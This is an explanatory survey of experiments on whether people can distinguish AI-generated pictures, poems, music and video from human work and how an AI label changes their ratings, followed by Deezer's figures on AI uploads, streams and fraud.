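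The effect appeared for all fifty pictures. It was nearly the same for favourites made by AI (21.8 points) as for those made by humans (22.4), so people recognising and loving real human skill can't explain it. It was just as large among people who had never seen any of the pictures before. Liking a picture made people more likely to be right about its maker if a human had made it, and less likely, by about the same amount, if an AI had.

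Of the people who gave AI art the lowest possible mark, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of its greatest admirers. Four in five of the critics who chose an AI picture believed that a human had made it. Yet the critics did slightly better than the other participants on the test overall, with 63.9% correct. Alexander suggested a charitable explanation for their choices: they may be tired of seeing so many careless AI images, which he had left out of his selection.

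Chen and colleagues offer four explanations for the link between liking a picture and thinking it human, and more than one could be true:

- Believing that a person made a work may increase one's enjoyment of it. This would explain why the link was strongest among people who loathe AI art (24.8 points) and weakest among its admirers (16.6).
- People may treat their own pleasure as evidence, reasoning that if a picture moves them, there must be a mind behind it. One respondent wrote, "i dont feel like ai would be this creative".
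- Some other impression, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, may make people both like a picture and think it human.
- People may simply want their answers to agree with each other.

The survey can't separate these, because Alexander never changed what people believed or how much they enjoyed a picture. He also asked people to pick their favourite last, so they could have chosen it from the pictures they had already decided were made by humans.

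The second explanation, that people infer a human maker from their own pleasure, would weaken DiCaprio's claim. When people say there's humanity in a work, they may partly mean that they're enjoying it. A cover could then seem to lose its humanity as listeners tire of the joke, even if nothing was missing from the recording.

Putting the two questions to different people can avoid the problem of consistent answers. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, paired fifty lesser-known paintings by famous artists with fifty imitations by DALL·E 2, the generator that Bennett Miller used. They asked 127 students which picture in each pair they liked more, without mentioning AI, and asked another 137 which one a computer had generated. The first group preferred the AI pictures more often than chance would predict. The second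 group also identified the AI pictures more often than chance would predict, though the effect was smaller.

The AI pictures that the first group liked most tended to be the ones that the second group found easiest to identify as AI-made. So the pictures did have some visible sign of their origin, and people who weren't looking for it liked it, or liked something that went along with it. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but they compared judgments by the same person, while van Hees and colleagues compared pictures across two groups. Rich colour, for example, might please someone choosing a picture for the wall but look suspicious to someone trying to spot AI work. The pictures were only 200 pixels square, though, which hides brushwork and the kind of muddled detail that Ilzo noticed, and DALL·E 2 dates from 2022.

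### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested how readers judge AI-generated poetry in a 2024 paper. According to its title, such poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and readers rate it more favourably. Newspapers reported that people preferred ChatGPT to Shakespeare. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all the poems and wrote a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), in which he explains the two experiments and then attacks the conclusions people drew from them.

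For the first experiment, Porter and Machery collected five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then had ChatGPT 3.5 write short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five. Nobody revised the poems or picked the best ones, so they are much closer to Ana's cover than Alexander's pictures are. Each reader saw the ten poems for one named poet and had to say which ones the poet had written. Readers were right 46.6% of the time.

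That is slightly worse than guessing. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, points out that readers must therefore have noticed some difference between the two sets of poems, but mistook the AI poems for the human ones.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT, on fourteen qualities such as beauty, wit and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that a named poet had written each poem, told another that an AI program had, and told the third nothing about the author. Smithsonian Magazine reported that readers who believed the poems were by humans rated them higher, regardless of who or what had written them. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and put the difference at 0.81 points on a seven-point scale for how good the poem was. Part of that difference may be due to prestige, because readers were given the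 name of a known poet and not just told that the author was human.

The group with no information rated the AI poems higher, giving them an average of 5.30 against 4.18 for the human ones. After rating each poem, these 230 readers guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. They called 61% of the AI poems human, compared with 55% of the poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky.

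Chen and colleagues found the same link with the poems as with the pictures. With the reader and the poem held fixed, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written a poem for each extra point they gave it for quality. This time readers rated the poems before guessing who wrote them, so they couldn't have favoured poems they had already declared human, although they may well have had suspicions while reading. Poems that readers believed a human had written scored 0.89 points higher than those they believed AI had written, a difference about as large as the effect of the explicit label.

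Davis objects most to the word "indistinguishable". ChatGPT 3.5 wrote almost nothing but short stanzas with simple rhymes. He devised a rule that labels a poem AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time. Readers could have done as well if they had known what to look for, but nine in ten read poetry a few times a year or less, and they seem to have expected AI verse to be stranger than it was. When they explained their guesses, they complained that poems didn't make sense more often about the human poems than about the AI ones.

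Porter and Machery thought that readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Davis agrees, and recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Richards gave his students poems without the authors' names, and they sneered at a great sonnet by John Donne but praised a sentimental ballad by an army chaplain. All those poets were human, so inexperienced readers who prefer the AI poems may only be showing that they like simple poems.

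Davis also found that one of the "AI" poems in the set was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so a reader who correctly said that a human wrote it would have been marked wrong.

### A listening test that 97% of people failed

Music is closest to DiCaprio's own examples. In October 2025 the French streaming service Deezer (2025) had the polling company Ipsos play three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and ask whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* later repeated the figure, along with Deezer's report that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads by July 2026.

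The Verge's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (2025) explained that listeners had to be right about all three tracks to pass, so someone who got two right was counted as unable to tell the difference. A person flipping a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time.

Only 3% passed, fewer than would be expected if everyone had flipped a coin for each track. Perhaps most people assume that a song is human-made unless something sounds wrong. If listeners had called each track human 70% of the time, regardless of what they heard, about 6% would have passed. Or perhaps the human track sounded artificial to them. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. The pass rate doesn't show whether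 people heard no difference or heard one and got it backwards. With only three tracks, a different choice of songs might also have changed the rate a lot. Deezer has an interest in the result because it promotes its own tool for detecting AI music.

None of this applies directly to the covers DiCaprio talked about, and a blind test of his first example is hardly possible. Michael Jackson died before the Weeknd released any music, so anyone who recognises the voice and the song knows that it can't really be Jackson singing. The soul version of "Bonita Applebum" would be a fairer test, at least with listeners who don't know Al Green's catalogue.

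### Video, advertisements and fiction

The video tests mostly use very short clips. In January 2026 Runway, which makes video generators, showed 1,043 people 20 clips of five seconds each. Half were real, and Runway had generated the rest from the first frames of real footage, without redoing any that came out badly. Runway's *The Turing Reel* reports that viewers were right 57.1% of the time and that fewer than one in ten "could tell the difference".

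To count as able to tell, a viewer had to get at least 15 of the 20 clips right. About 2% of people would do that by guessing, and 9.5% of viewers did. But about 8% would reach 15 if every viewer had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, so the 9.5% figure mainly reflects how short the test was. The average score is more useful, and it shows a small but real ability to tell. Viewers did best on clips of faces, hands and people in action, with 58% to 65% correct, and did worse than chance on animals and buildings.

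Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 viewers judge 36 silent clips lasting about ten seconds, including film scenes. Average accuracy was again 60%, but it varied widely by method. Viewers spotted 79% of the clips in which software had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written prompt. They also mistook about a third of the real footage for AI. In film scenes they spotted 55% of the Veo clips, a little better than guessing. Clips from newer systems are probably even harder to spot. *DF26* (2026), published in September with clips from seven recent video models, found that people were near chance at telling real videos of public speaking from generated ones.

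This may not hold for a whole film. A few seconds can show whether a face moves convincingly, but not whether a character's decision in the last act follows from a look on her face in the first. DiCaprio admired James Dean for what he exposed over a whole performance.

Advertisements are small, but they are at least complete works. For *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), Ipsos showed 20 ads to 3,000 American consumers, most of whom couldn't tell the AI ads from the human ones. The human ads dated from before 2021, and the researchers had AI make new ones from the same briefs, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026). The AI ads did worse on emotional engagement and slightly worse on predicted short-term sales.

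This result comes closest to supporting DiCaprio's complaint, because viewers responded less warmly to the AI work even though most couldn't tell it was made by AI. A lack of humanity could explain this, but the human ads were also finished campaigns that brands had paid for, and some viewers may have remembered them fondly.

Results for fiction point the other way, at least for excerpts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages that trained writers and AI wrote in the style of the same well-known authors. For each pair, three readers with graduate training in writing and about twenty general readers chose the better passage without knowing which was which. According to the University of Michigan's summary (2026), when the AI worked from simple instructions, the trained readers preferred the human passages, while many general readers preferred the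 AI's. After the researchers trained the AI on an author's own books, even the trained readers often preferred its passages, for both style and quality.

So the experts came to favor the AI's passages because it had been given more of one particular person's writing. A reader who felt a strong personality in those passages may have been responding indirectly to that person's personality.

### Why origin can matter when nobody can perceive it

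The choice of works can decide the result of a blind test. In March 2026 The New York Times ran a quiz with five pairs of passages. For each pair, an AI had picked a piece of strong human writing and then written its own version. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, preferred the human passage three times out of five, but objected that the AI had chosen the human passages, that some of them weren't especially good, and that one was easy to recognise. Alexander's respondents were self-selected readers of his blog who wanted to take a test about AI.

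Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, makes a more basic objection to Alexander's test and credits the objection to Read. The test measured how people react to a series of image files without any context, which isn't how people usually encounter art. In a gallery they see the paint itself, and usually the painter's name and something about when and why the picture was made. A blind test has to remove much of this to work. If the humanity of a work lies partly in what people know about its maker, the test removes what DiCaprio was talking about.

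DiCaprio's rule that art "has to come from the human being" could be a claim about where a work came from. If so, no score in a blind test can refute it. If a thief swaps a woman's wedding ring for a perfect copy, the copy isn't the ring her husband gave her, even if neither she nor a jeweller can tell the difference. A perfect score couldn't prove the rule either, since people can easily tell watercolours from oil paintings and both are art.

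The tests count against a different claim, that people can reliably sense a lack of humanity in the work itself. Most people can't do this with pictures, poems or short clips, and they often attribute AI work they like to a person. DiCaprio could accept these results and say that he was objecting to what he knew about the songs. Many listeners may share his concern. After Deezer's test, 52% of respondents said they were uncomfortable about not being able to tell the difference, which suggests that they care about more than the sound.

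## Experiments that label the same work as human or AI

Listeners may care who made a song but enjoy it just as much after learning that AI did. Researchers test whether this knowledge changes the experience with label experiments, in which they tell some people that a work is human-made and others that the same work is AI-made, as Porter and Machery did with their poems.

Suppose a researcher asks 200 listeners how much they like a soul version of "Bonita Applebum". She tells 100 of them, chosen at random, that a band recorded it and the other 100 that AI generated it. Both groups hear the same recording, so the sound can't explain a difference in their ratings, and the random split makes it unlikely that one group has many more soul fans than the other. If the first group's average is higher by more than luck would produce, the difference must come from what the listeners believed. That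 difference measures the human premium, the extra value people give a work when they believe a person made it.

The researcher has to lie to at least one group, and the premium will look smaller if some listeners don't believe the label. The gap also doesn't show whether the human label raised the ratings or the AI label lowered them. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on short fiction, included a third group that read the same AI-written stories with no label, which gives a baseline for both labels.

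### How researchers measure the gap

In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed people 200 AI-generated paintings next to human paintings, and kept 94 that people couldn't reliably pick out as AI. In their first experiment, 65 people saw 20 pairs of these AI paintings, with one in each pair labelled as human work and the other as AI work, and rated every painting from 1 to 7. The researchers swapped the labels between participants so that each painting carried each label equally often. The paintings averaged 5.29 when labelled as human work and 4.87 when labelled as AI work.

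A gap of 0.42 points is more substantial when ratings vary little, so researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Here the standard deviation was 1.008, after Wang and colleagues adjusted for some raters being more generous and some paintings more popular. Dividing the exact gap of 0.424 by 1.008 gives a standardised effect size of 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.42 means that a rating under the human label will be higher than one under the AI label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

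Effect sizes from different studies aren't always comparable, because researchers can divide the difference in ratings by different measures of variation. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 randomly labeled pictures, and the AI label lowered the ratings by only 0.18 points. Yet the effect size was 0.51, larger than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The figures fit a calculation that divides the gap by how much it varied from person to person, which was very little. An effect size calculated this way mostly measures how consistent the gap is.

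### De Rooij's meta-analysis

The broadest evidence on visual art comes from *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Alwin de Rooij, who teaches at Tilburg University, searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026). The experiments compared responses to art that people believed AI had made with responses to art that was labeled as human-made or had no label.

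De Rooij sorted the measurements using a model that divides the experience of art into perception, meaning and emotion. His published abstract describes the size of each pooled effect in words, and all three are statistically significant:

| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Pooled effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
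| Feeling and value, such as beauty and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning, such as intent and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

These effect sizes add up to 159, but Dolan reports that de Rooij extracted 191 from the studies. The abstract probably counts only those used in the three averages. Neither account explains the difference. Some of the other 32 may not have fitted any of the three categories, or de Rooij may have excluded extreme values.

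The results resemble DiCaprio's reaction to the covers, which he thought were brilliant but felt had no human presence. People in these experiments tend to like a picture only a little less when they think AI made it, but they find noticeably less meaning in it. *Humans versus AI* reports the same pattern for 30 pictures, all made by AI. The AI label lowered ratings of profundity and worth, but the differences in more superficial judgments were barely significant. That experiment dates from 2023, so it may well be included in de Rooij's average, and the two results shouldn't count as independent.

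The effect on perception is the most surprising of the three, and probably the weakest. It rests on six studies, which don't show that people literally saw duller colours. Someone who dislikes a picture may rate it lower on every question. In the experiment with 28 pictures, people rated brightness and colour along with skill, emotion, likely price and three other qualities, and the answers to all eight went together almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 1 is the maximum). This suggests that most people's ratings reflected one overall opinion of each picture rather than eight separate judgements.

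De Rooij also found that the results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The bias was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. It was also stronger among older people than younger ones, although Wang and colleagues' participants, who were about 24 on average, still showed a clear gap. With pictures of recognisable things, the bias about meaning was weaker than with abstract art, but the bias about emotional connection was stronger. De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI art may be temporary, like the early resistance to photography. The age difference is consistent with this, but also with people growing more suspicious of new techniques as they get older. Only repeating the same experiment over many years could distinguish between the two explanations.

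De Rooij also worried that many of the studies he pooled presented AI as an independent artist, when artists mostly use it as a material. People in those studies were judging something like the bot's songs, so their ratings may be weak evidence of how they would judge Ben's.

### When the label matters most

The way researchers measure preference can change the result. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated Art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate art on a scale and another 102 choose between two works. The results conflicted, with a preference for human art emerging when people had to choose. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that ratings may not be sensitive enough to detect the preference, and that comparing works is closer to how people encounter art. Choosing between two works may be more like shopping for a picture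 than watching a film, though. Showing a human label next to an AI label also makes it easy for participants to guess what the researcher is studying. Wang and colleagues, who used labelled pairs in their first experiment, accept that this probably widened the gap they found.

Their second experiment tested whether the bias is a gut reaction. All 126 students clicked a button to confirm the label before each painting appeared. One group then saw the painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and had 2.5 seconds to rate it on first impressions. The other group looked for at least five seconds and was told to think about the painting's meaning. The gap between ratings of "human" and "AI" paintings was 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective one. Reflection lowered the ratings of "human" paintings slightly, from 5.39 to 5.24, and those of "AI" paintings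 much more, from 5.27 to 4.79.

Wang and colleagues infer that people look for an intention behind the painting, assume that an AI work has none, and give up. But the instructions asked the reflective group to consider the intended creative meaning, which practically encourages people to mark down a picture they think nobody intended. A fairer version would have given that group the same five seconds without telling them what to consider.

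In the third experiment, 127 people rated paintings labeled as human or AI work, and about half also read a description of roughly 30 words for each painting. GPT-4, a language model, wrote the descriptions, which mentioned what was visible and what it might suggest, such as stillness or longing in a snowy forest, without referring to any maker. The descriptions significantly reduced the gap between the ratings for the two labels, mainly by making the "AI" paintings more interesting to people. So people may rate AI pictures lower partly because they lack help interpreting them, which they can get without a human artist.

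In *Neural correlates of evaluative bias against artificial intelligence-labeled versus human-labeled artworks*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied how the label affects brain activity. In two studies with 125 people in total, participants rated identical paintings lower when they were labeled as AI. In one study, electrodes on the scalp recorded a larger P300 for paintings with the human label. The P300 is a change in voltage that typically comes about 300 milliseconds after something catches a person's attention. The other study used near-infrared light to track oxygen in the blood, and found more activity in the right angular gyrus, a region whose functions include understanding meaning.

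Zhang and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention to the paintings labeled as human-made and processed them more deeply. This is plausible, and it makes it less likely that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But if people respond differently to the two labels, their brain activity must differ too, and the recordings can't show whether they had a good reason for responding differently.

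### Music and stories

In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played one-minute piano pieces to 300 Americans. Four were by human composers, including Beethoven and Mozart, and four were by AI software that had used those pieces as models. Wu and Holmes randomly labeled each piece "Human" or "AI". Listeners reported imagining a story during 57% of the pieces labeled human and 50% of those labeled AI. They also found their stories slightly less engaging when the piece was labeled AI, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether a human had really composed the piece made no significant difference.

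A larger experiment found no clear advantage for songs labelled as human-made. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) told 400 people in Britain and the United States that they were taking part in a study of music and memory. Each person heard three Norwegian songs and read a short description of each song's supposed creator. The creator was always a human musician for half of the listeners and always an AI model for the other half, so nobody compared the two. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they liked the songs, how beautiful they found them or how moved they felt.

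The recordings were much like the AI covers DiCaprio described, because Norwegian singers performed the songs and software then replaced their voices with cloned ones. The result doesn't rule out an effect of the label. When the descriptions were neutral, the AI group's ratings were about 4 points lower out of 100 for liking and nearly 6 points lower for beauty, though these differences could have been due to chance. The experiment was big enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.3, but it could easily have missed one as small as Wu and Holmes's.

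The evidence of a premium for human work is much stronger for writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated poems and stories lower when they believed that AI had written them. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. According to Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, the researchers tried to remove this penalty by changing the style and the characters, having people read about how capable AI is, and giving the software a name and a gender, but none of these worked reliably.

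In three of the experiments, readers were told that a person had written the story using AI as a tool. They judged it just as harshly as when they thought AI had written it alone. If film audiences react as these readers did, they would judge AI-assisted work by DiCaprio's young film-maker as harshly as work made by AI alone. The readers' view seems closer to the headline "AI can't be art" than to what DiCaprio said.

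### Effort, minds and human uniqueness

One proposed cause is effort. *Know Your Author* suggests that an AI label may make people imagine a work "generated in seconds". In the experiment with 28 pictures, the label had its largest effect on how expensive a picture looked (0.57) and a strong effect on how skilful it seemed (0.48), as we'd expect if people were judging the labour behind it. But effort alone doesn't easily explain why readers marked down work by a person using AI as much as work by AI alone, unless they assumed the person had done hardly anything.

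Wu and Holmes favour a different cause, the listener's sense of a mind behind the work. Their listeners sensed less intent to express something in pieces labelled as AI. In an earlier study, 99 people heard only human music and guessed whether a human or AI had made it. The intent they sensed predicted whether they imagined a story, and once the researchers accounted for this, the guess no longer did. One would expect this result from Ted Chiang's argument that language needs an intention to communicate. The analysis was exploratory, though, and imagining a story could itself make listeners sense an intention.

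The third cause is the belief that only humans can be creative. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who found a work less creative when it had an AI label and so felt less awe. In the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are*, the whole difference came from people who held this belief strongly. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that people who loathe AI art were especially likely to think their favourite works were made by humans. But the belief that only humans can be creative isn't necessarily a prejudice, since someone could reach it by reasoning, as the Pope did.

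Raj and colleagues measured several possible causes and found that perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings. If their readers meant expressive authenticity, this finding is very close to DiCaprio's claim. But a reader told that a machine wrote a story may call it inauthentic just because of the label, and the researchers didn't vary authenticity separately from the label.

### Prejudice, or part of what people value

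The human premium could be a prejudice, or it could show that human origin is part of what people value in art, as DiCaprio believes. A comparison with a wedding ring helps to separate these possibilities. If a thief swaps the ring for a perfect copy and its owner finds out, she isn't prejudiced for caring less about the copy, because she valued the original ring's history. But she would be wrong to say that the copy is duller.

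The AI label produces both kinds of reaction. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, with 3,590 people, one group judged the writing as art and another judged qualities such as coherence and logic. The label lowered the ratings in both groups. Since a label can't make a story less coherent, the second group's lower ratings look like prejudice, as does at least some of the effect on colour and brightness.

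Some of the premium also seems to come from a general suspicion of AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants, found an average effect of −0.21 for AI across many markets. The small effect on liking that De Rooij found may be little more than this general suspicion, but the moderate effect on meaning is probably more specific to art.

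AI judges favour the human label even more than human readers do. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested both on passages based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. The human label gave a passage an advantage of 13.7 percentage points with the human readers and 34.3 points with the AI models. Haverals thinks the models absorbed the bias from human culture during training. If so, a judge can learn to favour the human label without ever being moved by a work of art, and some people may have learned it the same way.

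The best evidence that people value human origin is that the label affects how meaningful they find a work more than how much they like it. A work's meaning depends partly on who made it and why, so the label gives people information about its meaning but not about its colour. People also respond to other facts about a maker. In a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, listeners liked a song about 8 points less, out of 100, if they had read that the musician mistreated people. But ratings fell by a similar amount when listeners read about an AI model's bad behaviour, which is odd if they were reacting to a person.

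In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people would give up more money or time to finish a story if they believed a human had written it. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it. The others knew that it was AI work and rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they spent about as long reading it. They also offered almost exactly as much of a fifty-cent bonus, and as many minutes of typing, to find out how it ended. This was true even of the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing.

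Fifty cents isn't much, and a reader halfway through a story may want the ending whether a person or an AI wrote it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* mentions a working paper by three German economists that found a different result for music. People were willing to pay less for AI music once they knew its origin, mainly because of pop listeners.

People may also give AI art a low rating in protest. Wang and colleagues point out that many people object to AI art because it threatens artists' jobs or because companies trained the software on artists' work without permission. Among Abel and Johnson's readers who said they'd pay more for human writing, 64% gave writers' livelihoods as a reason. Someone who rates an AI story lower for that reason isn't necessarily prejudiced, but also isn't responding to a lack of humanity in the story.

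A researcher could separate prejudice against AI from valuing human origin by playing people one soul recording of "Bonita Applebum" under four descriptions. She would tell some listeners that a band had played it, and others that it was the work of Ben, Ana or the bot, explaining what each had done. She would then ask whether the singing was in tune and how much the song meant to them. If people value the human contribution, the ratings for meaning should fall steadily from the band to Ben, then Ana, then the bot, while the ratings for tuning stay the same. If they are prejudiced against AI, ratings for meaning should fall by about the same amount for all three AI versions, and ratings for tuning should fall too. Raj and colleagues' experiments on AI as a tool are the closest to this design, and their results look more like prejudice. But "using AI as a tool" could describe either Ana's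 eight words or Ben's month of work.

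## Whether AI songs and covers last with listeners

Label experiments record what people think of a work soon after they encounter it. DiCaprio's complaint was that AI covers get their "15 minutes of fame" and then disappear. Testing that would require knowing how many people played a song at its peak and how many still play it a year or two later. Companies publish figures like these for very few AI songs, and most of those aren't covers.

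### How people make AI covers

DiCaprio's two examples call for different methods. To make Michael Jackson sing a song by the Weeknd, people normally use voice conversion. This keeps the words and melody of a vocal recording and replaces the singer's timbre, the quality that lets us tell two voices apart when they sing the same note. It works roughly like this:

1. Software separates the Weeknd's voice from the backing.
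2. A second program breaks the singing down, moment by moment, into speech sounds, pitch and loudness, and discards as much of his timbre as it can.
3. A model trained on Jackson's recordings rebuilds the singing from that information, in Jackson's timbre.
4. The user mixes the new voice with the original backing.

The result sounds like Jackson, but the Weeknd decided when to breathe, which words to stress and how long to hold a note. A human singer therefore made most of the choices in the performance, though not Jackson.

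To make a soul version of "Bonita Applebum", people would use a song generator such as Suno or Udio. In one common design, developers compress recordings into sequences of codes, each representing a fraction of a second of sound, and train a model to predict the next code, much as a text model predicts the next word. The user supplies lyrics or an existing recording and names a style, and the system produces a new track with vocals and instruments. It can follow the tune of a ballad fairly closely, but for a rap it has to make up most of the tune, as well as the phrasing that voice conversion would have taken from a singer.

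### Deezer's figures on uploads and listening

Deezer, the streaming service that commissioned the listening test, scans new tracks for traces that song generators leave in the audio. In April 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of all uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. These tracks drew only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer identified about 85% of those streams as fraudulent.

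The fraud exploits the way streaming services pay musicians. Spotify, Apple Music and several others give each artist a share of royalties equal to their share of total streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Someone can upload thousands of AI songs, have bots play them, and collect royalties without anyone listening. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that the royalty pool is finite, so each of these payments leaves less for everyone else.

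If 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated songs on Deezer are fraudulent, and those songs get 1–3% of all streams, then genuine plays of them make up roughly 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Bots also play human music, and Deezer put fraud at 8% of all streams in 2025. If all fraudulent streams are excluded, AI songs account for roughly 0.16–0.49% of listening. Deezer usually says "up to" 85%, so the genuine share could be somewhat higher.

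Uploads have kept growing since then, but the published share of listening hasn't changed. In July, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported 90,000 AI tracks a day, and said AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads at the June peak. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) repeated those figures for the company in October. Both statements put AI music at 1–3% of streams, so its share could triple and still fall within the published range. In September 2025, Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* put the share at about 0.5%, with up to 70% of those plays fraudulent. That leaves about 0.15% of streams as genuine listening to AI music, so the genuine share has probably held steady or risen since.

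Uploads are new, while streams are spread over decades of recordings, so the gap between AI music's 44% of uploads and its less than half a per cent of listening doesn't show that people have rejected it. Human songs released this month also get a small share of streams. In the United States, only 43% of on-demand audio streams in 2025 went to tracks from the previous five years, according to That Eric Alper's *Global Music Streams Hit 5.1 Trillion In 2025*.

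A bigger problem is that Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. In its July statement, Deezer attributes the low share of streams to this policy, which it describes as "drastically limiting their organic reach". Deezer's Manuel Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that the company had wondered whether AI songs were a new musical scene, perhaps one that appealed to young people. It took them out of playlists partly to see how many people would seek them out. The figures therefore give a reasonable idea of how many people look for AI songs, but a poor one of how many would enjoy hearing one after a song they liked. Deezer could measure the policy's effect by applying it to a random sample of new songs made by humans.

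People who switched to Deezer from other services provide some evidence. Deezer reported in November 2026 that, of more than 53,000 people who switched in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In Deezer's latest survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track is enough to count, so the 57% figure doesn't show that these people had saved a lot of AI music. If one saved song in a thousand were AI, someone with about 840 songs would have a 57% chance of having at least one. We also don't know how often these people play the tracks, or whether they chose them individually or saved a playlist that somebody else had made.

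Deezer was the only streaming platform publishing figures of this kind in April 2026, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports that Bandcamp has banned AI tracks and Tidal has stopped paying for them. An AI song could therefore do well on one service and be missing from another.

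Deezer's totals fit DiCaprio's claim only loosely. They cover fully AI-generated tracks, which probably leaves out a voice conversion that uses the Weeknd's own backing and phrasing. They also measure AI music's popularity at one time, not whether it fades, and most AI uploads never get fifteen minutes of fame.

### "Heart on My Sleeve", "BBL Drizzy" and the soul covers

In April 2023, an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", the best-known AI song of that year. It was an original song that used voice conversion to imitate Drake and the Weeknd. It had millions of views on TikTok and about 600,000 plays on Spotify within two weeks, and streaming services then removed it after Universal Music, the label behind both singers, complained. Fans reposted copies, and people still bring the song up in arguments about AI music, but because it was removed so early, we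 can't tell how many people would have been playing it a year later.

Other musicians helped "BBL Drizzy" last longer than a joke normally does. The comedian Willonius Hatcher wrote the lyrics in April 2024, during Drake's feud with several other rappers, and used Udio to turn them into a 1970s-style soul song mocking Drake. The producer Metro Boomin built a beat from it and invited people to rap over it, and a great many did. Drake then rapped over it too, on a song by Sexyy Red. By 26 February 2026, Hatcher's catalogue as King Willonius had 27.01 million streams in the United States, according to *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026), a report for the data company Luminate. That total covers all his songs, so it doesn't measure how many people still play "BBL Drizzy".

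The songs most like DiCaprio's second example are AI soul versions of rap hits. The Guardian Nigeria's *How AI is giving classic hits a vintage soul makeover* listed some of the most popular in December 2025. It reported about 170 views for one upload of Lil Wayne's "A Milli" and a few thousand for the Notorious B.I.G.'s "Juicy", while short clips often reached tens of thousands. Lil Wayne himself had reacted to a version of "A Milli", so the song's whole audience must be far larger than 170. Different channels post their own versions, so the views are split among them. 50 Cent's "Many Men", which has AI soul and rock versions, presents the same difficulty. To learn whether these covers vanish, someone would have to find every copy and record its views again a year later.

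### AI acts on the Billboard charts

Xania Monet is an AI singer created by Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses Suno to set her own words to music. In 2025 Monet reached number 3 on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs chart and became the first known AI act with enough airplay to enter a Billboard radio chart.

TechRound gave the act's total in November 2025 as 44.4 million US streams. Soap Central's *Solomon Ray to Xania Monet, a list of AI artists* gave totals for two others at about the same time, probably also for the United States, and Schomer's report gives later ones:

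| AI act | Total streams, late 2025 | Total US streams, 26 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet | 44.4 million | 117.24 million |
| Juno Skye | 1.6 million | 12.58 million |
| Enlly Blue | 5.3 million | 5.73 million |

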